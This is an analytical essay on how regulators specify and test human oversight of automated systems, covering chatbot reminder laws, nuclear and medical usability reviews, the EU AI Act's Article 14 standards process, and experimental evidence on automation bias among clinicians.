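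The three-hour reminder is easy to check with a clock, but the duty to other users is much vaguer. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't clarify how to apply the reasonable-person test. The law firm suggests that companies give the notice even if they think many users already know, because people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The vagueness probably does little harm here, since an unnecessary notice costs almost nothing.

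According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required a notice to all users at the start of every interaction and every three hours afterwards. The final text requires the repeated reminder only for users the operator knows are minors, so an operator that avoids learning users' ages has fewer duties. The reminder also never reaches a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every evening.

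China's rules on human-like AI interaction services have been in effect since 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required a pop-up or similar reminder for adults as well as minors after two hours of continuous use. Both this number and the other country's three hours look like somebody's sense of what is too long, since it is hard to see what evidence could make two hours right in one country and three in the other.

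Evidence on whether such notices work comes mainly from other products. In a 2019 study in *Marketing Science*, Luo and colleagues had chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as experienced staff, but purchases fell by about 80 per cent when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a reminder more like the three-hour one, a pop-up on an online slot machine after 1,000 consecutive spins. Five players in about 10,000 sessions stopped at that point before the operator introduced the pop-up, and 45 did in a similar number of sessions afterwards, a ninefold increase that still left more than 99 per cent carrying on.

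The two results are compatible because the customers on the telephone learned something new, while the gamblers already knew they had been playing for a long time. Most people who use a companion chatbot every day know it is software, so the reminder is closer to the gambling pop-up and may have a similarly small effect. Neither study involved companion chatbots, though, and a lonely fifteen-year-old may respond differently from a gambler.

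From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they have referred a user to a crisis service. This is a count of the notices they displayed, so it won't show whether anyone called the service or how many people in distress the system failed to recognise.

### How the nuclear regulator reviews a design programme

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required new control rooms to reflect "state-of-the-art human factor principles". Inspectors could not check that directly, so the commission's staff wrote a guide to reviewing how an applicant had arrived at its design. The *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) first appeared in 1994, and its third revision in 2012.

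The guide divides the applicant's work into twelve elements, which the reviewers examine in turn. The applicant has to show that it has a qualified human factors team and has studied what went wrong at earlier plants. It decides which functions to give to people and which to machines, then analyses every task left to people to establish what information and controls they need. Malone and colleagues blamed the lack of this analysis for the missing displays at Three Mile Island. The applicant also works out how many operators the plant requires and identifies the human actions on which safety most depends. The reviewers then examine the interface itself, along with the written procedures and the training. The last elements cover testing, installation and the monitoring of operators' performance once the plant is running.

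Testing has two parts. Verification checks, on paper or at the panel, whether each task has the displays and controls that the analysis called for and whether these follow accepted design guidelines. Validation tests whether operating crews in a realistic simulator can run the plant safely with the whole design, including its procedures and staffing. The applicant must define the measures and passing criteria beforehand. Whatever falls short goes on a list of discrepancies, which the applicant must resolve or justify.

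The guide is unusually specific about how a validation can go wrong. The crews should not include members of the design organisation or people who took part in earlier evaluations, and the applicant should not pick crews for being especially good. The scenarios should not favour familiar, well-structured events or ones that can only end well. Boeing's simulator sessions, in which the pilots had a single problem with fairly clear symptoms, would probably not have met the condition on scenarios.

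This is a process requirement with a performance test near the end. It suits an industry that builds few plants, each with years of review and a full simulator. A company that releases new software every month could not repeat the process for every release.

### Why fifteen users, and what they can miss

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, sets out a lighter version for medical devices. The manufacturer first identifies who will use the device, where, and for what tasks. It then picks out the critical tasks, such as setting the dose on an infusion pump, that could cause serious harm if the user performs them wrongly or not at all. After trying out and improving early versions, it runs a validation test of the final design in realistic conditions, giving participants no more training than real users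 would get.

The FDA asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a pump for both nurses and patients at home needs at least 30. Observers record every error and near miss on a critical task, and afterwards ask the participant what happened. The test has no pass mark, but the manufacturer has to trace each problem to its cause and show that changing the design further would not usefully reduce the risk. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it has to persuade the agency in some other way.

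How much can 15 people reveal? Suppose a design problem trips up a fraction p of users. One participant avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the participants are independent of one another, all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the test reveals the problem at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A test with 15 users has about a 79 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten (1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79). The chance falls quickly as problems get rarer.

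| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 10 people | Chance with 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 14% | 299 |

A test with 15 participants will usually miss a problem that affects one user in a hundred, although that problem would affect about 1,000 people if 100,000 used the device. About one such test in 20 would miss even a problem that affects 18 per cent of users.

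The FDA supports its figure with a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who repeatedly drew random groups from 60 people who had tested the same software. Groups of 15 found at least 90 per cent of the problems that the full 60 had found. But the formula gives a 55 per cent chance that none of the 60 would encounter a problem that affects one person in a hundred, so the comparison leaves out many of the rare problems. Testing with 15 people is a reasonable way to find common faults in a design, but it can't show that a rare and dangerous error won't happen. For that, the manufacturer relies on its analysis of the tasks or on a design that makes the error impossible.

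The same arithmetic applies to requirements with a pass mark. The hypothetical rule for the 737 MAX required at least 19 in 20 crews to stop the unwanted movement. To be 95 per cent confident that a design meets it, a regulator would need to test 59 crews and have all of them pass.

The formula also holds only if the problem can appear in the test. Boeing's simulator sessions left out the accompanying alerts, so difficulties caused by those alerts had zero probability of appearing, however many pilots took part.

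### What health-record vendors did with a testing rule

American hospitals and doctors had a reason to buy certified electronic health records, because federal payments depended on using them. To get a product certified, a vendor had to apply user-centred design to the functions most likely to endanger patients, such as ordering drugs. It also had to state which design process it had followed and report the results of a usability test. The government called this criterion safety-enhanced design.

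In 2015 Ratwani and colleagues published a review in *JAMA* of the reports from 41 of the largest vendors. Thirty-four per cent had not stated their design process, although the criterion required it. Sixty-three per cent had tested with fewer than 15 people, and only 22 per cent had tested with at least 15 people who had a clinical background. Seven vendors had no physicians among their participants and two had used their own employees, yet all the products were certified.

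These figures measure compliance, not software quality. They show that the certifying bodies accepted reports that did not meet the written requirement, and that a requirement to test achieves almost nothing if it lets the vendor choose the testers.

The government responded to the second problem in its next version of the criterion, which set a minimum of ten participants for each function. A test with ten people has a 65 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten. In December 2025 the US health department proposed to remove the criterion as part of a wider cut in certification requirements, but vendors remain bound by it until a final rule removes it. Removal would save them some paperwork. But the evidence from 2015 is a better argument for enforcing the criterion than for dropping it, since a third of vendors visibly failed to follow it and it has therefore not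 been properly tested.

### Checking, ageing and evasion

A feature requirement takes far less work to check. A tester with one car can establish in an afternoon whether the warning comes within five seconds, while a test of whether drivers respond to the warning needs dozens of drivers. But checking the feature establishes only that the warning is there. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the minutes of a January 2026 meeting at which China's delegate to the UN working party asked whether there was any evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The head of the drafting group answered that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, and the chair of the working party said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. By then the regulation had been in force for 16 months and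 was about to get its third version.

That pace also shows how quickly requirements for detailed features become outdated. The regulation took effect in September 2024, and the proposal to allow hands-free driving is dated less than three months later. The working party sent another large set of changes, on manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, to a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, delegates were disputing by May whether to add provisions for using the systems on "highway-like roads", a concept that China's expert called incompatible with his country's road classification. Each change reopens the negotiation and gives manufacturers with a new product another chance to ask for more.

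Rules on process last longer because they mention no particular technology. The nuclear guide has kept its basic structure since 1994, through the change from dials to screens. Fully automated cars have no driver to warn, so a table of warning times in seconds could not apply to them. The rules the UN forum adopted for these cars in June 2026 also rely on process: audited safety processes, evidence that the system "poses no unreasonable risk" and continuous monitoring, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

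Users often get around rules that prescribe features. A driver can avoid attention warnings by hanging a weight on the steering wheel or glancing up for a fifth of a second, and the manufacturer has little reason to stop a customer who finds the warnings annoying. When a rule prescribes a test, the developer can get around it by choosing easy scenarios or friendly participants. The drivers' tricks are easier to discover, because anyone can buy the car and try them.

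Rules that prescribe features make sense where the hazard is well understood and people benefit from finding the same design everywhere. A driver who rents an unfamiliar car should not have to learn a new set of warnings, and the drafters of Regulation 171 wanted a common standard for this reason. Such rules make less sense for a companion chatbot, because nobody yet knows which notice helps. A legislature could instead require chatbot operators to test different reminders on their own users and report what people did next, which would cost a large operator very little.

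Such a rule would have to specify what the health-record rule left open, including who takes part in the tests, what counts as a failure and who checks the report. It should also require the results to be published. Ratwani and colleagues could expose the gaps in the vendors' testing because the certification programme published the reports. The FDA generally treats manufacturers' validation reports as confidential, so outsiders cannot check the testing of infusion pumps in the same way.

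## How EU law passes the decision to standards committees

A legislature that doesn't know which features work or how to test for them can set the aim and leave specialists to work out the details. The European Union has done this in its AI Act, which states in general terms what the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. A joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is turning those terms into requirements detailed enough for developers to follow.

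### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, is responsible for this. It must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things, each of which leaves developers with questions to answer.

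| Overseers must be able to | Questions the article leaves open |
|---|---|
| understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | How soon must they notice an anomaly? |
| remain aware of automation bias | Does awareness have to change what they do? |
| interpret the output correctly | How often, and after how much training? |
| decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How long may an override take? |
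| intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | What counts as a safe state? |

Every row is vague enough that two inspectors could disagree about it, and this is deliberate. EU product laws have since 1985 set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

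Article 14 does contain one requirement that an inspector could check as written. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. The legislature was therefore able to set a number itself when it wanted to.

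Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, policing and emergency patient triage, so the hospital's ranking system would qualify. A coding agent normally would not, so Article 14 would not cover the approval prompts of a product like Claude Code. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, under which human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A provider therefore can't do what Boeing did with MCAS and obtain a lower classification by assuming an attentive user.

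The Act splits human oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider builds in oversight measures where technically feasible and identifies any others the deployer should carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the triage system, the developer would build the override button and the hospital would assign a nurse with enough time to use it. But the provider decides which measures to leave to the hospital before it knows how busy the hospital gets.

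These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices. The regulation's recitals give the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

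The Commission had proposed that the duties should start only once the standards and other support were ready, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes for people following the work. The final law has fixed dates, unlike the American duty on pilots' response times. However, providers may go on selling a type and model that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as they don't significantly change its design. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.)

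### From a request to the Official Journal

The procedure starts when the Commission sends a request to the standards organisations. The Commission made its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act existed, and replaced it in 2025. According to its list of frequently asked questions, the Commission wants standards in ten areas, including data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight.

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21, which they had set up in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain, and divide into working groups. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write the text or vote.

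When a draft is ready, the national bodies publish it for a public enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the bodies had 12 weeks to do this for the committee's standard on quality management. Anyone from a member country may comment, even if they don't belong to the national body. A second, formal vote normally follows.

In October 2025 the two organisations shortened this procedure for key AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. A nurse who spots a serious flaw might see it corrected only in the second edition, after developers have built products to the first. A month later the committee's calendar still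 included meetings to resolve comments, so some corrections may come sooner. The organisations also asked for a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They describe the measures as exceptional and temporary.

The Commission assesses the standard against the Act and its own request, using a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This last criterion is awkward for human oversight, because much of that oversight depends on the deployer's staff. A standard might require the provider to state how many trained people its system needs, but it can't require a hospital that uses the system to employ them.

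The Commission's checks have some effect. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. Later that year, the Commission's comments on the cybersecurity draft led to a comprehensive rewrite. But the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law. On that view, it could reject a reaction time that conflicts with the Act, but not one it merely considers too long.

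If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so an authority has to prove that the system breaks the law. Providers can comply in other ways, but then they have to show that they comply. For most uses in Annex III, including triage, Article 43 lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside examiner, unless the system is also a product that needs one. A company can therefore help write the standard and then declare that its own product meets it. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

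The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the quality management standard was the first AI Act standard to reach this stage. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, almost nine months after the enquiry closed.

### The draft on human oversight

The committee first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, and in December 2025 it expected to open the enquiry on 23 January 2026. By March it had moved transparency and oversight to a separate Part 3, listed under that title in *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), the project page of Serbia's standards body, ISS. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text that went to enquiry in May, covers only logging. BSI published the draft of Part 3, by then limited to human oversight,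 on 30 July, six months after the planned enquiry date.

This draft, prEN 18229-3:2026, is about 30 pages long. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN has published the draft's table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

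The main chapter begins with risk management. It has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", choosing and documenting measures, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Further clauses cover overload and conflict, and reviewing who has been given oversight duties.

A committee could write a requirement about reaction time in at least two ways (both examples are invented):

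> The overseer shall be able to stop the system within five seconds.

> The provider shall determine how quickly a wrong output could cause harm, and shall show in a test that representative users can intervene within that time.

The standard has to cover both patient triage and the marking of exams, and no single figure could suit both. The second wording would fit either, but it leaves the choice of figure, and much of the choice of test, to the provider. The first wording better meets the Commission's criterion that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices. The committee therefore has to find a wording that is precise enough for the Commission and still works in every sector.

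The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In an emergency department, a doctor might go through last week's rankings, or a nurse might respond to an alert or watch the queue throughout her shift. A review comes too late for the patient whose ranking was wrong, though it can protect later patients. An alert helps only if the system detects that something may be wrong, and continuous monitoring requires attention that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain for long.

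Another part of the draft covers measures the deployer carries out, and has a clause headed "Limitations on residual risk". Residual risk is what remains after the provider has taken its own precautions. How much of it a provider may leave to a hospital's nurses is partly a technical question, because it depends on what nurses can catch, but it is also a value judgement, like choosing how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one patient.

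The draft has one clause about awareness of automation bias and another about testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, which a provider might try to satisfy with a warning in the manual, so the committee's testing clause is a useful addition. But it takes up less than a page. Unless it or another standard specifies who takes part and what counts as failure, a provider could run the test on its own staff, as two health-record vendors did. Experiments provide the evidence on a separate question, whether even well-chosen overseers can resist automation bias.

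The draft then gives one clause to each of four functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe-state transition. In the ordinary sense of the words, a nurse disregards a ranking when she ignores it, overrides it when she substitutes her own, and reverses it when she undoes it after it has taken effect. The meaning of a safe state is less obvious. An industrial robot can usually just stop moving, but a triage screen that went blank would leave the nurses without a list of their patients, so a safe halt might have to show the patients in order of arrival. A separate part on remote biometric identification systems covers the interface for reviewing matches and the independence and competence of the reviewers.

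A table in the final pages matches the standard's clauses to the Act. The table matters legally because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a cited standard covers.

The German comment period ended on 7 October 2026. Other countries set their own dates. CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have announced the overall result by early December. If the result was positive and the later steps take as long as they did for the quality management standard, the Commission would cite this standard in July 2027. Providers would then have about five months before the duties apply to the uses in Annex III.

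### Who takes part

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation, requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the participation of small companies, consumer organisations, and environmental and social stakeholders. The two organisations must report on this every year, and every six months for the AI standards. But the regulation does not reserve a share of the seats for these groups or give them a vote. The national standards bodies vote, and each forms its position in its own committee.

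The EU funds four European associations to represent the groups named in the regulation, and all four follow the AI work. According to the Commission, Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The consumers' association, ANEC, has experts in every working group. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness and joins several technical discussions, while the environmental coalition, ECOS, mostly monitors the work. Other organisations take part, including Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. None of the four funded associations specifically represents patients, although Article 14 is meant to protect them when a hospital uses AI.

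EU grants average €366,000 a year for ETUC and €1.37 million for ANEC. These sums have to cover standardisation in every field that concerns workers or consumers, and a single standard can take years of meetings. The associations told the Commission's evaluators that the length and cost of the process hold them back, as does a shortage of people who understand standardisation. They also said that fragmented participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe. This is a serious handicap because the national bodies have the votes, so an association would need allies in many national committees to change the result.

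Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that the work was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission replied that it had no official statistics, but that a questionnaire begun in March 2025 suggested that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts.

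That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It combines four groups with different interests, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. A headcount also doesn't show who writes the text. A company that pays an engineer to attend every meeting will probably have more influence than an academic who comes to a few. But the complaint also needs better evidence for the word "dominated", and the committee's secrecy makes it hard for either side to provide any.

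### What outsiders can see

Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations taking part. The code of conduct bars participants from revealing, without consent, who contributed information in a meeting or whom that person works for. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. Some names do become public, however. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU programme that funds standards experts, lists three people involved in the human oversight draft, with their countries.

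The public can't read the draft until it is almost finished. DIN's catalogue page lists it at €105.20 or more, although people who want to comment don't necessarily have to buy it. BSI's page has a link for reading the draft and commenting online. CEN (2025) states in its annual report under Regulation 1025/2012 that all the national bodies give draft national standards to anyone who asks, and that 31 of the 34 have an online platform for comments. So the price is probably a smaller obstacle than learning that the draft exists and understanding it in time. BSI's page showed four comments in early August, but BSI had published the draft only days before, so this doesn't show how many people eventually responded.

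Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support the critics' demand for more openness. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the Commission accepts that the judgment requires it to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. The Commission replies that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the second ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It adds that disclosing these would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

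This may be a correct reading of the judgments, but it oddly gives citizens a stronger right to read the standard once they can no longer influence it than while the committee is still deciding what it should require. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend but can't compel the Commission to act.

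### Whether a technical committee should decide

The main argument for using a committee is expertise. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies should take part because they will be the standards' main users. Its officials told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise had caused much of the delay. Excluding developers would worsen the shortage and remove the people who know how their systems fail. A committee can also keep the requirements consistent with one another.

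Setting requirements through standards committees has been slow so far. Five years after CEN and CENELEC set up the committee, the Commission had cited one standard. The legislature had also postponed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, partly because the other standards were late. The shortcuts that followed weakened the enquiry, the only stage open to everyone.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would shut out companies that make AI systems. That is a good argument against requiring experts to be free of conflicts, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret, because the committee could publish every expert's employer and clients without excluding anyone. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess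 how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. CEN-CENELEC's members earn money by selling standards, and a list of employers would hardly reduce those sales.

The objection about legitimacy would remain even if the committees' membership were public. The EU has long used standards for products such as toys and lifts, mostly to prevent injury. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, as stated in the first recital of the text from the Council of the European Union. Technical expertise doesn't settle how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable, or how much of the risk a provider may leave to someone else's staff. The national delegates who vote on a standard have no electoral mandate to decide these questions.

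The Commission assesses each standard, and Parliament can object. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. Defenders of the system can argue that these powers keep elected institutions in control, but the powers are mostly useful for rejecting a standard that fails to meet the law. They are much less useful for questioning a value judgement that the law leaves open, particularly when rejection would mean further delay.

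The standardisation request would be a better place to settle such judgements. The Commission writes the request and, under Regulation 1025/2012, can use it to specify what a standard must contain. After consulting the public, the Commission could set the share of a system's serious errors that overseers must catch in each type of use, and leave the committee to work out how to test whether they do. The committee would keep all its technical work, and Parliament could hold the Commission to account for the number.

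## Whether people can do what oversight rules ask of them

Anyone who sets the share of errors that overseers must catch needs to know what share people can catch. Lawmakers who require human oversight have rarely looked into what people can do. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) found that they appeal to rights and dignity but seldom cite evidence that human oversight protects either.

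### What 41 policies demand

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk score, one used by courts in criminal cases and the other by Allegheny County to decide which families to investigate for child neglect. He found the documents through searches and earlier literature, so the counts describe only his collection.

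Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, following Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An agency can get around such a rule by having an employee click "accept". Another fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice. Article 14 of the then-proposed AI Act sets similar requirements.

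Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what oversight rules ask. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also notes an exception in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

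Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt and shifts the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green adds that even perfect overseers would not make every system acceptable, since someone who objects to police surveillance of a neighbourhood will still object if officers catch every false match.

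He therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first ask whether the use is so objectionable that the law should ban it. If not, it would ask how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. The agency would run these tests in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring overrides after adoption.

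The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's written case. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. National agencies could publish their plans for comment, as American regulators do with new rules.

This proposal requires only that people's performance at oversight vary enough to need checking, even if they do well in some settings. The experiments support that much.

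### How often professionals catch a wrong answer

In 2023, Wang and colleagues had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals check the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. With the AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. But in 132 of the 290 mistakes they made with it (45.5 per cent), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the scan correctly without it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for AI errors, cites this as the kind of failure that Article 14's clause on automation bias "anticipates and cannot prevent". None of the clinicians the team interviewed afterwards believed the AI had misled them.

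The 45.5 per cent makes the result sound worse than it was, because it is a share of the mistakes made with the AI, which were far fewer than the 1,020 or so the clinicians made without it in 8,000 readings. The AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of readings. The clinicians got 77 per cent of these right unaided and 67 per cent when they saw the wrong diagnosis. Automation bias therefore lowered their accuracy on these readings by about ten percentage points, but they still corrected two in three of the AI's errors, and together they and the AI made fewer mistakes than the AI or the average clinician did alone. Some of the 132 may also have been ordinary inconsistency, since in 0.8 per cent of readings a clinician switched from a wrong answer to the right one against the AI's advice.

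These were favourable conditions for an overseer. The clinicians had one question to answer, no patients waiting, and a briefing that included examples of the AI's mistakes.

Readers did much worse in a study of breast scans. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting how suspicious each scan looked on a standard scale. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

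| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares different scans, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly unaided. The studies introduced the AI in opposite ways, one with examples of its errors and the other with ten correct answers in a row. This difference may explain part of the gap, though nobody varied the introduction within one experiment. If it does, a provider's sales demonstration could affect how many of the AI's errors a hospital's staff later catch.

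### When a person makes the result worse

Oversight can also add errors, because a person who can overrule the system will sometimes overrule it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring the differences between averages in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks these results down by ability: the combination beat both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

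Most of those experiments used older software that sorted cases into categories, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in the latest update, which covers generative AI and almost entirely different experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35).

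AI agents found and read the papers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments measured different things, including speed and creative quality, and those that tested the AI alone may be unusual. Still, two largely separate sets of studies have now found that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and its overseer corrects a share d of the wrong outputs and spoils a share f of the right ones. She reduces the total number of errors only if

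e × d > (1 − e) × f

In the knee study, the AI was wrong in about 9.1 per cent of readings (e), and the clinicians corrected 67 per cent of its errors (d) but introduced errors into 0.7 per cent of its correct readings (f). In every 100 readings, they therefore removed about 6.1 errors and added 0.6. If d and f stayed the same while the AI improved, the benefit would disappear once the AI's error rate fell to about 1 per cent. The same person can therefore reduce errors overall when checking a mediocre system but increase them when checking a good one. Green points out that this is the usual situation, since agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff who must then check them.

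However, the inequality counts all errors equally. If a hospital considers a missed patient ten times as bad as a needless change to the ranking, and those are the two errors at stake, the left side is ten times as large. The break-even point in the example then falls from one wrong output in 100 to about one in 1,000. The meta-analyses measure average performance, which can get slightly worse even while the overseer prevents the few errors that matter most. They are therefore strong evidence against the claim that a person always improves accuracy, but weaker evidence against requiring someone to guard against disasters.

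### Explanations, confidence and deciding first

Designers most often try to help overseers by explaining the AI's output. RSNA's *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which physicians received either local explanations, which point to the part of the image behind the advice, or global ones, which show more generally how the system reaches its conclusions. When the advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8 per cent of cases with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. At these rates, local explanations would produce more correct diagnoses overall unless the AI were wrong in over three-quarters of cases. But that gain came from physicians trusting the advice faster, whether or not it was right, and local explanations did not help them catch errors.

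Explanations also failed to protect clinicians from an AI with a systematic bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. In MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, a physician not involved in the study said the difference between the two drops was not significant. With an ordinary AI and explanations, accuracy rose by more than four points.

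Explanations may work better if people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never learned the correct answers. Where participants received explanations but no answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where participants received both, the pair did better (g = 0.30), though this estimate rests on 24 results and could be due to chance. No study had compared the two conditions directly.

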